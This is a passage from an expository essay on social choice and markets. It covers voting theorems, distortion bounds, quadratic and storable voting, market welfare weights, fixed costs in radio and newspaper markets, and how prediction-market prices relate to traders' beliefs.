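- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose preferences always decide the result.

Head-to-head majority voting fails only the ordering condition, because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails independence, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Fifteen people vote on four options:

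- One ranks them B, A, C, D.
- Six rank them A, C, D, B.
- Eight rank them C, A, B, D.

C wins with 37 points to A's 36. If the first voter submits the ranking A, B, D, C instead, A wins by 37 to 36. The order of A and C has reversed, although no voter has changed which of the two they rank higher.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every voting rule is equally bad, or that any rule fails often, although the political scientist William Riker interpreted it as a proof that populist democracy is impossible. Black's restriction to single-peaked preferences is one way around the theorem. Limited evidence from polls taken before and after group discussions suggests that talking about an issue can bring people closer to disagreeing along a single dimension.

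Using utilities is another way to avoid the theorem's impossibility result, but only if they can be compared between people. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if each person's utilities are on a private scale. It disappears if we can compare people's levels of welfare or the sizes of their gains and losses, or if everyone's scale has the same zero point.

Lotteries also help, by meeting a probabilistic version of all five conditions. Suppose a town draws one voter at random and adopts that person's whole ranking. The result has no cycles and respects every unanimous preference. The chance that A ranks above B depends only on how many voters prefer A to B, and no voter can be sure of deciding the result.

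### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that accepts every possible set of rankings, always picks exactly one winner, and can elect at least three different options. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator, or there are some elections in which a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The Borda example is one of these elections, because the first voter prefers A to C and can make A win by ranking A first and C last.

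The theorem doesn't show how often people will lie. A voter needs to know a lot about the other ballots to benefit from a false ranking, and under some rules it is computationally hard to find one that helps. Some strategic votes also seem harmless. In the US presidential election of 2000, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore, a compromise they preferred to George W. Bush.

The theorem does not apply to majority rule between two options, just as it does not apply to the median rule or the random ballot. But a rule that nobody can manipulate may still produce a bad outcome, because even honest rankings leave out how much people care.

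### Measuring the loss

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss, called distortion, in 2006. Distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all elections and all utilities that fit the ballots:

*distortion = largest possible value of (welfare of the best option ÷ welfare of the chosen option)*

A rule with a distortion of 1 always chooses the best option, while one with a distortion of 3 always achieves at least a third of the best possible welfare. For a lottery, the measure uses expected welfare.

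Rankings put no limit on how much more one voter might care than another, so researchers usually give each voter one unit of utility to divide among the options. Suppose 51 people slightly prefer a pool to a library, with utilities of 0.52 and 0.48. Another 49 get a utility of 1 from the library and 0 from the pool. The pool wins the vote, but its total utility is 26.5, while the library's is 73.5. The library's total is 2.8 times the pool's, and this ratio approaches 3 as the vote gets closer and the majority's preference gets weaker.

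Choosing the library on the same ballots would be no safer, because the 51 might care much more than the 49. Tossing a coin would give an expected utility of 50 and reduce the ratio to about 1.5.

The potential loss grows with the number of options. Under plurality rule with *m* options and *n* voters, the winner has at least *n/m* first choices, and each of those voters gets at least 1/*m* of a unit from their favourite. The winner's total utility is therefore at least *n/m²*, while no option's total can exceed *n*, so distortion is at most *m²*. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) reports that distortion grows like *m²* for the best rules that always pick one option and like √*m* for the best lotteries. With a hundred options, distortion would be roughly 10,000 for those rules and 10 for the lotteries.

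For small elections, *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) calculates that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below 1.5 with two options, 1.84 with three or 2.30 with five. Drawing one ballot at random has a distortion of 4 with five options.

A good worst-case guarantee is a poor guide to how well a rule usually performs. Plurality does well on this test even though it ignores everything except first choices, while the Borda count has no finite limit on it. If people have different first choices but the same second choice, the Borda count can elect that second choice even if it is worth nothing to anyone. Yet Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues proved in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that the Borda count gives the highest expected welfare of any ranking-based rule if each utility is an independent draw from the same uniform distribution.

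### When preferences are distances

The limits are much lower if voters and options have positions in a shared space and each voter's loss is their distance from the winner. In the town's vote on parks, the total distance is 300 steps for option 5, 340 for option 9 and 360 for option 2. The Borda count and Condorcet's test both chose option 5, which has the lowest total distance. Plurality chose option 9, with 1.13 times that distance, and instant-runoff voting chose option 2, with 1.2 times.

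Other elections can be worse. Shah explains why with two voters and two options, which we can place at 0 and 10 on a line. Each voter ranks a different option first. The voters might be at 0 and 5, making the total distance 5 for the option at 0 and 15 for the option at 10. Or they might be at 5 and 10, which reverses the totals. The voter at 5 is equally far from both options and could rank either first, so the ballots are the same in both cases. Any rule that always picks the same option from these ballots can therefore produce a total distance three times the minimum. A coin toss has an expected total of 10, twice the minimum.

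In 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved that a rule can keep the ratio at or below 3 in every election, however many options there are. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler rule, Plurality Veto, with the same guarantee. Each option starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those with points left, and the last option with a point wins. In the town, this elects option 5 whatever order the voters go in. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, also has a ratio of at most 3.

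Lotteries can do better, and their best proven guarantee improved from 3 to 2.753 in 2024, then to 2.5, 2.1441 and 2.1248 in 2026. No lottery can guarantee less than 2.1126, so little room for improvement remains. OpenAI's models supplied Shah's proofs and the main ideas in Cai and colleagues' analysis.

The 2.1248 result builds on stable lotteries. One version gives each option a probability so that, if two options are drawn with those probabilities, a random voter prefers any given rival to both at most a third of the time. This guarantees a ratio of at most 7/3. In the town, the lottery would choose option 2 with a 39 per cent chance, option 5 with 26 per cent and option 9 with 35 per cent. It protects against the worst case, but in an ordinary election like this one its expected total distance is about 338, much worse than choosing option 5.

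The results also depend on how much of each ballot a rule uses. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) studies rules that use only the share of voters who prefer each option in every head-to-head contest.

| How researchers model preferences | What the rule uses | Best distortion with one fixed choice | Best distortion with a lottery |
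|---|---|---|---|
| Each voter's utilities add up to 1 | Full rankings of *m* options | Grows like *m²* | Grows like √*m* |
| Distances | Full rankings | 3 | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| Distances | Head-to-head vote shares | Between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 |

Distances give better guarantees because they limit how strongly anyone can prefer one option to another. Nobody in the town can lose more than seven steps by getting option 9 instead of option 2. But the guarantees assume that a step matters equally to everyone, so they don't cover the earlier case in which each step mattered twice as much to the people at 9, which made option 9 the best choice.

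### When ballots are noisy

These worst cases also assume that people with a very slight preference always vote in line with it. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, instead suppose that voters make mistakes, and make more of them when two options seem almost equally good. If a voter's utilities for X and Y are *u(X)* and *u(Y)*, both between 0 and 1, then

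*probability of ranking X above Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(X) − u(Y))))*

A higher β means fewer mistakes. With β at 4, each of the 51 people who slightly prefer the pool has a 54 per cent chance of voting for it, while each of the 49 who want the library has a 98 per cent chance of voting for it. The library now wins by about 72 votes to 28. The votes of people with weak preferences partly cancel out, so the vote count reflects how much people care.

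Under this model, the Borda count has a distortion of at most about 4.15 when β is 4, however many options there are. The same limit applies to Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. Plurality does worse, because its distortion can grow with the number of options or exponentially with β, whichever is smaller. The distortion of a random ballot grows in proportion to the number of options.

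The Borda count and Copeland's rule look much better under this model than in the classical worst case, but the limit on their loss rises roughly in proportion to β, so the guarantee weakens as voters become more accurate. The guarantee also fails if lukewarm voters reliably support one side out of habit or party loyalty. The model may therefore suit quick comparisons of unfamiliar options better than elections between well-known parties. RLHF usually relies on a version of it.

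### Letting people spend their votes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proof by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that, with two options, a majority vote maximises total utility if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake in the decision. But people asked to report their own stakes would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Giving each person a limited budget of influence for several decisions discourages this, because using more on one decision leaves less for the others.

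Storable votes are a simple way to let voters show how strongly they feel. Each member of a committee gets a fixed number of votes to spread over a series of decisions. In the experiments Casella, Gelman and Palfrey report in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, people cast more votes on the decisions they cared about more. They didn't follow the theoretically best strategy exactly, but the results were almost as efficient as theory predicted.

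Quadratic voting adds a rising price. Casting *v* votes on a decision costs *v²* credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Suppose a voter would give up *U* credits to make their preferred option win, and one extra vote has a probability *p* of changing the result. The expected net benefit of *v* votes is

*pUv − v²*

The voter should keep buying until the benefit of a little more voting power, *pU*, equals its cost, 2*v*. This gives

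*v = pU / 2*

If *p* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the option with the greater total value wins. When each step matters twice as much to the people at 9, an ordinary vote between options 5 and 9 still elects option 5 by 55 to 45. Under quadratic voting, the people at 9 each buy twice as many votes as the others, so option 9, which has the smaller total loss, wins by 90 to 55.

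Other pricing rules don't have this property. If *v* votes cost *vᵃ* credits, the number people buy is proportional to *U* raised to the power 1/(*a* − 1). When *a* is close to 1, someone who cares slightly more buys far more votes, so the voter who cares most decides the outcome alone. When *a* is very large, everyone buys about one vote, as in an ordinary election. Lalley and Weyl (2018) proved in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price picks the better option for every possible set of values, provided that everyone agrees on *p*.

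Rational voters do not quite satisfy that proviso. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, analysed a choice between two options in a large electorate. Each voter knows their own value for the options, which is drawn independently from a bounded distribution known to everyone. Voters care only about the result and what they pay, and an almost tied vote produces an outcome between the two options. Under these conditions, the expected share of welfare lost shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

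But voters don't all have the same influence in this model. Suppose most of the value is on one side. If the members of that side felt safe and bought hardly any votes, a single determined opponent could buy enough to win alone. So they buy just enough votes that only an opponent with the most extreme values would find this worthwhile. Such an opponent can still overturn the result, but the chance that one exists falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters.

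### A test on four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both systems on 647 Californians in May 2016, using four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot. The propositions covered bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. People said how they would vote, then divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each one was.

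About half of them then received one extra vote to add to any proposition, a simple form of storable votes. The rest used a simplified version of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or a single vote worth 2, so concentrating votes reduced their total weight.

Both systems produced the same four results as majority voting. To test other electorates, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 of them from the survey answers. They scored each system by the share of the possible gain over coin tosses that it achieved, measured in importance points. The table combines both groups and averages over three assumptions about how people use their votes.

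| | Majority voting | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Simulations where a minority wins at least once | – | 18% | 34% |
| Share of those simulations with lower welfare than majority voting | – | 14% | 13% |

Majority voting already did well here, so there was little to gain, and the differences in average gain were not statistically significant. Voters also made more mistakes than the table suggests. In simulations using the votes people actually cast, welfare was lower than under majority voting in 28 per cent of the storable-vote simulations with a minority win, and in 36 per cent of the quadratic-voting ones. In the quadratic group, 40 per cent chose the single heavy vote, although it was the best choice in theory for only 24 per cent.

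### Misjudgement, collusion and wealth

People who misjudge their influence can change the result of a quadratic vote. In the choice between options 5 and 9, suppose the people at 2 and 5 think their votes are twice as likely to matter as the people at 9 think theirs are. They then also buy two votes each, and option 5 wins by 110 to 90, even though it has the larger total loss. A fixed budget for several decisions corrects some of this, because a voter who overestimates their influence equally on every decision will still divide the budget the same way. It doesn't help if one side wrongly believes that a particular contest is close. Lalley and Weyl cite laboratory experiments in which votes were roughly proportional to values, with some noise, but they advise against using the system in high-stakes politics before more small-scale trials.

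Collusion is harder to prevent. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls it the most worrying weakness of the system, with or without fixed budgets. Each additional vote costs a person more credits than the last, so a group can get more votes by spreading purchases among its members. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two people who each have 100 credits and care about different projects. If each spends everything on their own project, each project gets ten votes. If each instead spends 50 credits on each project, each project gets about 14. Someone who can open a hundred accounts and put one credit in each gets a hundred votes, while the same 100 credits in a single account would buy only ten.

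Identity checks can stop people from opening extra accounts. The LessWrong discussion *quadratic voting and collusion* covers another defence, which is to make ballots so private that voters cannot prove how they voted. This makes buying a stranger's vote risky, but it won't stop friends or party members who trust one another from colluding. One commenter argues that an open coalition between groups isn't collusion. If so, organisers would need to decide which kinds of cooperation to allow.

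If votes cost money, rich people can buy more votes than others who care just as much about an issue. The quadratic price reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, since someone who spends a hundred times as much gets ten times as many votes. Lalley and Weyl propose replacing money with "voice credits", which a community could hand out equally and people could spend only on votes.

When every voter gets the same number of credits, their votes show which issues matter most to each person, but not who cares more overall. Someone who found all four California propositions urgent had the same 100 credits as someone who barely cared about any of them. Giving both the same number is a decision about fairness, and their votes can't show which of them would lose more if both were outvoted.

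## Whose tastes do markets supply?

Friedman argued that buyers with different tastes, unlike voters, can each get what they want. In the town, the fifteen people at 5 could buy their own type of good without outvoting anyone, and the other eighty-five would lose nothing. Friedman thought that markets put less strain on a society than politics does, by "rendering conformity unnecessary".

The argument holds for goods that people can use separately, if buyers have money and producers can make a small quantity as cheaply per unit as a large one. In practice, some buyers have far more money than others and small quantities often cost more per unit, so markets supply some tastes much better than others.

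### Weighting people by their money

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply matches demand and no buyer or firm can do better by changing its plans. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that the resulting distribution of goods maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and identified the weights.

Suppose person *i* gets utility *Uᵢ* from their purchases, including an amount *xᵢⱼ* of good *j* at price *pⱼ*. A sensible buyer adjusts these amounts until the last unit of money brings the same utility whichever good it goes on. For every good the person buys,

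*∂Uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ = δᵢ × pⱼ*

Here *δᵢ* is the person's marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more unit of money. Now imagine a planner who gives each person a weight *αᵢ* and divides up the same goods to maximise *Σ αᵢUᵢ*. The planner keeps moving good *j* between people until one more unit of it has the same weighted value for everyone who has some. If that shared value is *pⱼ*, then

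*αᵢ × ∂Uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ = pⱼ*

Both equations hold together only if

*αᵢ = 1/δᵢ*

An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the rich have a low *δᵢ* and a high weight.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, consider a case where utility rises with the logarithm of the amount a person has. The market then maximizes a sum of utilities in which each person's weight equals their wealth, a principle they call "one dollar one vote". Suppose two such people have $9 and $1 to spend on ten sacks of flour. At $1 a sack, the richer person buys nine and the other buys one. A planner who weighted their utilities equally would give them five each. To choose the market's division, the planner would have to give the richer person's utility nine times the weight.

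Like any sum of utilities, this one needs a common scale, because doubling all the numbers in one person's utility function halves that person's weight without changing anything they buy. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest a scale based on the smallest differences each person can notice, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. They also point out that trade does not cause the inequality, since markets start from whatever people already own. If money were the only good, there would be nothing to trade, and the rich would still have the higher weights.

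Negishi used the weights as a mathematical device to prove that an equilibrium exists, and did not recommend them as a standard of fairness. But some climate models now use them to choose policies. Stanton (2009) explains in *Negishi Welfare Weights* that a model maximising global welfare without them would recommend equalising incomes between world regions, and that the weights prevent this by freezing the current distribution of income. Modellers who want advice about carbon emissions may see equalising incomes as a distraction, but the weights also affect the advice about emissions. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) examines how the best carbon price depends on the weights, a question that has had much less attention than how to weigh future people against present ones.

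### When a group is too small to serve

Negishi's proof assumes that production never becomes more efficient as it grows. This rules out fixed costs, which a producer pays once however many units it sells. Designing a car, running a radio station and training an AI model all involve large fixed costs.

Suppose each of the hundred townspeople spends 1 on goods of their own type and won't buy any other. Supplying a type has a fixed cost of 30 and no other costs. Sellers can cover that cost by serving the 40 people at 2 or the 45 at 9, but not the 15 at 5, who get nothing. If those 15 people spend 3 each, they bring in 45 and sellers will serve them too. If the fixed cost then rises to 42, the people at 5 and 9 still get their goods, but the 40 people at 2 don't.

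| Spending per person at 2, 5 and 9 | Total spending at 2, 5 and 9 | Fixed cost per type | Positions served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 40, 15, 45 | 30 | 2 and 9 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 40, 45, 45 | 30 | 2, 5 and 9 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 40, 45, 45 | 42 | 5 and 9 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40, 15, 45 | 42 | 9 |

In the last row, everyone spends the same and only the largest group gets what it wants, as under plurality rule. In the third row, fifteen people with more to spend get their good while forty others go without. A group needs enough total spending to cover the fixed cost, either because it has many members, because its members spend more, or both.

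Even a group that values a good at more than it costs may not get it. Suppose five of the fifteen people at 5 would pay up to 5 each for their good, and the other ten would pay up to 1. The good is worth 35 to them in total, and its fixed cost is 30. But a seller who must charge everyone the same price can take in at most 25, by charging 5 and selling to five people. (A seller with one price also has to think mainly about buyers who are close to not buying.) Radio has a version of this problem, because stations earn money from advertisers and listeners can't pay more for a format they love. *Race and radio* (2001) argues that formats with small audiences can therefore be worth more to society than they cost but earn too little from advertising to survive.

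### When rivals cluster and when they spread out

Many people will buy something close to their favourite, so sellers also have to decide how to position their products. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, imagined two shops on a street with customers spread evenly along it. Each customer buys one unit, whatever it costs, from the shop where the price plus transport cost is lower. The street can also represent a range of qualities, in which case the transport cost represents the loss from buying something other than one's favourite.

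If prices are fixed, each of two shops gains customers by moving towards the other, because it keeps everyone behind it, so both end up in the middle. Hotelling thought that shops would also move together when they set their own prices, and complained of "an undue tendency for competitors to imitate each other".

In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (1979), d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse found a mistake in this argument. When the shops are close together, either can take all of its rival's customers with a small price cut, so no pair of profitable prices is stable. If the shops are the same distance from opposite ends of the street, stable prices exist only if each shop is within the quarter of the street nearest its end.

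They then assumed that transport costs rise with the square of the distance, which guarantees stable prices wherever the shops are. In this version the shops move as far apart as they can. Suppose the street is 10 units long and transport costs equal the distance squared. Shops at the two ends each charge 100, serve 5 units of street and make a profit of 500. If one of them moved one unit inwards, it would serve about 5.17 units. But the shops would compete harder on price, so it could charge only 93, and its profit would fall to about 480.

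Shops at 2.5 and 7.5 would be more convenient for customers than either pattern. The average customer would be 1.25 units from the nearest shop, compared with 2.5 units when both shops are in the middle or one is at each end.

The difference between the two results helps to explain why parties might converge when shops don't. Voting takes the same effort whichever party a voter chooses, so parties, like shops with fixed prices, can't protect their margins by moving apart. They may still stay apart when voters at the extremes might abstain, as Downs described. Smithies (1941), in *Optimum Location in Spatial Competition*, observed that the Democrats and Republicans had very similar platforms in 1928, when neither risked losing supporters at the extremes by moving to the centre. By the time he was writing, both parties had to worry about losing those supporters.

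Sellers sometimes cluster together and sometimes differentiate themselves. *Consumer Informedness* notes that firms in many industries compete on price and still locate together, and suggests that this is partly because buyers don't know about all the alternatives. In a study of early twentieth-century American newspapers, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2012) found that households preferred papers that shared their politics, and that papers tried both to match local opinion and to differ from their competitors. Competition greatly increased the range of political views in local papers.

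### Copying the popular format

Radio stations funded by advertising charge listeners nothing, so they can't compete on price. In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner modelled how they choose what to broadcast. In his model, each listener wants one format and switches off if no station offers it. Stations with the same format split its audience equally, and each new station picks the format that will bring it the most listeners.

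If the hundred townspeople are the audience, the first station broadcasts for the 45 people at 9 and the second for the 40 at 2. The third does best by copying the first, because half of the 45 is more than the 15 people at 5. The fourth copies the second and gets 20 listeners. No station serves the people at 5 until at least the fifth, which could get 15 listeners either by serving them or by becoming the third station for the people at 9.

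These audience sizes match the points that proportional approval voting gives for each extra member, so ten stations would divide between the formats exactly as the town's ten council seats did between the positions. Extra members who hold the same position are useful on a council because each brings another vote, but extra stations with the same format are mostly waste in Steiner's model, since a listener needs only one station with the right format.

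Steiner concluded that a single owner might serve listeners better than competitors would. Someone who owned three stations in the town would run one of each format, because a duplicate would only take listeners from the owner's other stations. George (2001) argues similarly in *What's Fit To Print* that a newspaper merger may lead the new owner to make the papers less alike. But the argument depends on how picky the audience is. If the people at 2 and 9 would rather listen to the format at 5 than switch off, a single owner could reach all hundred with one station and close the other two.

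When people will accept a second choice, one group can also lose out because another has grown. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, gives an example in which a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people buy only apples, and another five prefer bananas but will buy apples if there are no bananas. An apple seller can survive by serving all ten. Then five people arrive who buy only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple seller with five. The apple seller closes, and the people who buy only apples get nothing, although there are as many of them as before.

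### Who gains when a group grows?

Waldfogel looked for these effects in 246 American radio markets, using 1997 data. Formats with mostly Black audiences attracted 61 per cent of Black listeners but about 3 per cent of other listeners, whom the paper classes as white. The table shows how stations and listening varied with the size of each group. "Listening" is the share of a group that has the radio on for at least five minutes in an average quarter of an hour.

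| | With a million more white residents | With a million more Black residents |
|---|---|---|
| Stations in formats with mostly Black audiences | 0.6 fewer | 6.9 more |
| Other stations | 4.6 more | 12.8 fewer |
| Listening among Black residents | No clear change | Up about 3 percentage points |
| Listening among white residents | Up about 0.4 percentage points | No clear change |

A million is a very large increase for most of these places. Even in the 100 markets with separate data on Black listeners, the average Black population was 190,000. For every 100,000 more Black residents, the estimates imply about 0.7 more stations in formats with mostly Black audiences and 1.3 fewer in other formats.

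Each group gained from having more of its own members nearby and little or nothing from having more of the other group. White residents had fewer stations in markets with more Black residents, but didn't listen noticeably less, perhaps because every market had at least seven stations outside the mostly Black formats. The loss of stations fits the example of the fruit sellers. Two-thirds of Black listeners chose other stations in markets with one station in a mostly Black format, but only a third did in markets with four or more, so the other stations had lost part of their audience.

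The evidence that groups benefit from being larger is stronger than the evidence that they harm each other. In the abstract of the published version (2003), which covers 247 markets, Waldfogel describes the effects between groups as "much smaller and nonmonotonic", meaning they don't consistently rise or fall as a group grows.

Newspapers provide a clearer case of harm. The fewer products a market can support, the more it resembles an election with one winner, because groups with different tastes have to share what is available. A typical American city has many radio stations but only one major daily paper. In *Who Affects Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?*, George and Waldfogel (2003) found that Black people were more likely to buy a daily paper in places with larger Black populations, and white people in places with larger white populations. They found a similar pattern for Hispanic and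 non-Hispanic readers, but not for groups divided by education, income or age. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, Waldfogel's research also found that in cities with more white residents, papers leaned further towards white readers' tastes and Black residents were less likely to subscribe.

### Is a smaller choice a sign of bias?

A planner who cared equally about everyone might still give a small group fewer products, because each product would cost the same but serve fewer people. In *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014) therefore propose a different test, which compares how many extra people the last product for each group serves.

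In their example, a majority of 1,000 people and a minority of 500 each buy only products aimed at them. The first product attracts a quarter of a group, the second another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Every customer pays 1, the products aimed at a group share its customers equally, and each product costs 100 to supply. The majority then gets four products and the minority gets one.

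The majority's fourth product has about 117 customers, enough to cover its cost of 100, but only 31 of them are new. The rest switch from the majority's other three products. A second product for the minority would cost the same and bring in about 62 new customers, twice as many. Nobody supplies it, because the minority's two products would then have fewer than 94 customers each, too few to cover their costs. A planner would choose the market's result only if they gave each member of the majority about twice the weight of a member of the minority.

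These are implicit weights like Negishi's, except that they come from group size rather than wealth. Berry and colleagues estimated that in American radio in 2005, the weights were two to three times higher for white listeners than for Black listeners, and 1.5 to 2 times higher for non-Hispanic listeners than for Hispanic listeners. The ratio was smaller for Hispanic listeners partly because they did about half of their listening on stations aimed at the majority, compared with a quarter for Black listeners.

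The estimates depend heavily on what advertisers pay. Earlier research suggested that stations aimed at minorities earned about 25 per cent less per listener, and the main results take this into account. If every listener instead brings in the same revenue, the weight for white listeners is only 1.6 to 2 times that for Black listeners, and there is little evidence of any gap for Hispanic listeners. Berry and colleagues also had no direct data on what stations cost to run, so they inferred the costs by assuming that anyone could open a station and that people kept doing so until it stopped being profitable.

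### New entrants and cheaper technology

Waldfogel brought this research to a wider audience in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), and several defenders of markets replied. One, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, disputed the assumption that anyone could open a radio station. He or she argued that American regulators spent decades helping large broadcasters keep out very small stations, which might have served unusual tastes. A shortage of frequencies probably doesn't fully explain Waldfogel's results, because he found similar ones in the 60 markets with fewer than 750,000 people. But that check doesn't show what would have happened if very small stations had been legal everywhere.

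The critics argue more broadly that fixed costs can fall. An entrepreneur who finds a cheaper way to run a television channel can profit from viewers whom nobody served before, as cable companies did with channels about history and fishing. A seller can also spread a fixed cost over more places. If the town shared its market with an identical town, there would be thirty people at 5, just enough to cover a fixed cost of 30. *Waldfogel's "Tyranny of the Market"*, from the Independent Institute, notes that internet and satellite radio have done this for music by gathering scattered fans into an audience worth serving. Waldfogel predicted this in 1999, when these services were just starting.

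Luis Aguiar and Waldfogel later found that the number of new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, as digital technology made music cheaper to record and distribute. Nobody can reliably predict which songs people will like, so some releases that would once have seemed too risky turned out to be popular. This is good evidence that lower costs increase variety, though it doesn't measure how much of the gain went to people with unusual tastes.

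Some goods still have high fixed costs or don't travel. Restaurants have to find their customers locally. A drug for a rare disease such as Tay-Sachs may have too few patients worldwide to pay for its development. A larger market can also change what existing customers get. Waldfogel gives the example of Hollywood, which made more action films as foreign sales grew because they export well. This disappointed Americans who preferred films with more dialogue.

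The critics also doubt that governments would do better. The Independent Institute's post argues that paying taxes for a product you don't want is a more serious harm than missing out on one that nobody makes. Waldfogel's proposals are modest, such as subsidies for public radio and flights to small towns, and the post reports that he accepts it is hard to tell whether they raise welfare. His comparison of bookshops with public libraries does show that public provision can reach different people than markets do. Bookshops open mainly in rich and populous areas, while governments also put libraries in places with fewer people, and the supply of libraries responds about equally to the size of the Black and white populations.

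## Does a price reflect the average person or the marginal one?

A seller with one price has to think mainly about the marginal person, the buyer who is indifferent between buying and not buying at that price. Customers who would have paid much more pay the same as everyone else, so sales figures don't show how much they care. This affects the quality of products and which groups get products at all.

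### Quality and the marginal buyer

Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, analysed a monopolist that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. Suppose a seller charges 50 and has eleven customers. Ten are committed buyers who would pay up to 51, and the eleventh is the marginal buyer, who would pay no more than 50. An upgrade would cost the seller 20 in total. The committed buyers value it at 5 each and the marginal buyer at 1, so its total value to customers is 51.

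To keep all eleven customers, the seller can raise the price by only 1, which adds 11 to revenue. If it charges 56 instead, it loses the marginal buyer and revenue rises only from 550 to 560. Neither increase covers the cost of the upgrade, so the seller doesn't make it, even though the customers together value it at more than twice its cost.

More generally, let *P(x, q)* be the price at which the seller can sell *x* units of quality *q*. A small improvement in quality raises revenue by

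*x × ∂P/∂q*

which is the number of buyers multiplied by the marginal buyer's valuation of the improvement. Its full value is the number of buyers multiplied by their average valuation. The seller improves quality too little when the marginal buyer cares less about it than the average buyer does, and too much when the marginal buyer cares more. If the marginal buyer valued the upgrade at 2 and the others valued it at 1 each, the seller could charge 52 and collect an extra 22. It would make the upgrade at a cost of 20, although buyers would gain only 12 from it. A regulator who wanted to correct either mistake would need to know the average valuation, which, as Spence pointed out, prices don't reveal.

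Sellers can sometimes avoid the problem by offering several versions. In Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality*, a monopolist offers everyone the same list of qualities and prices, and different buyers choose different versions. The seller in the example could charge 54 for the upgraded product and 50 for the basic one. The ten committed buyers would choose the upgrade, raising revenue by 40. This works for a bigger screen or a softer seat, but not for a feature that all customers must share, such as a bus route.

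### What a prediction-market price measures

Prediction markets raise a similar question about beliefs. Beliefs differ from preferences, since someone can want a new park and still expect the council to cancel it, but a prediction market also turns a wide spread of views into one number. Lux and Sapozhnikov (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowds*, put the trading volume of these markets at nearly $64 billion in 2025.

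A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) showed that the price can be quite different from the traders' average estimate of the event's probability. People often read a price of 40 cents as that average, or as a 40 per cent probability.

Suppose the hundred townspeople bet on whether a new park will open on time, and each has $1 to spend. Forty think the probability is 0.9 and sixty think it is 0.3. They are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected winnings, so each spends the whole dollar on whichever side they think is underpriced.

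Let *p* be the price of a contract that pays if the park opens on time. The opposite contract then costs 1 − *p*. If a share *s* of the traders think the probability is higher than *p*, they can buy *s*/*p* contracts per head of the whole population. The others can buy (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*) of the opposite contract. Every contract needs a counterpart on the other side, so

*s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p)*

which simplifies to *s = p*. The price settles where a share *p* of traders have a belief higher than *p*. In the town, that price is 0.40. The forty optimists buy 2.5 contracts each and the sixty pessimists buy 1⅔ each, which makes a hundred on both sides. The mean belief is 0.54 and the median is 0.30, so the price matches neither.

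The price would still be 0.40 if the forty optimists were certain that the park would open on time, or if they thought the probability was only 0.41. A price therefore puts only loose limits on the mean belief. The mean is highest when the share *p* of traders above the price are certain of the event and everyone else is just below the price:

*p × 1 + (1 − p) × p = 2p − p²*

It is lowest when the traders above the price are only just above it and everyone else thinks the event is impossible:

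*p × p + (1 − p) × 0 = p²*

At a price of 0.40, the mean belief could be anywhere between 0.16 and 0.64. The range is widest at a price of 0.50, from 0.25 to 0.75, and narrows as the price approaches 0 or 1. Manski also found that the price stays the same if traders move their beliefs towards it without crossing it. If budgets differ and richer traders tend to believe different things from poorer ones, *s* has to be a share of the dollars instead of a share of the traders.

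### Cautious traders bring the price closer to the mean

Few people would bet everything they have because a price looked one cent too low. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to an earlier version of Manski's paper with a model of traders whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Each extra dollar matters less to these traders as they get richer, so they bet cautiously. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys *x* contracts to maximise

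*q × log(y + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) × log(y − xp)*

The best choice is

*x = y × (q − p) / (p(1 − p))*

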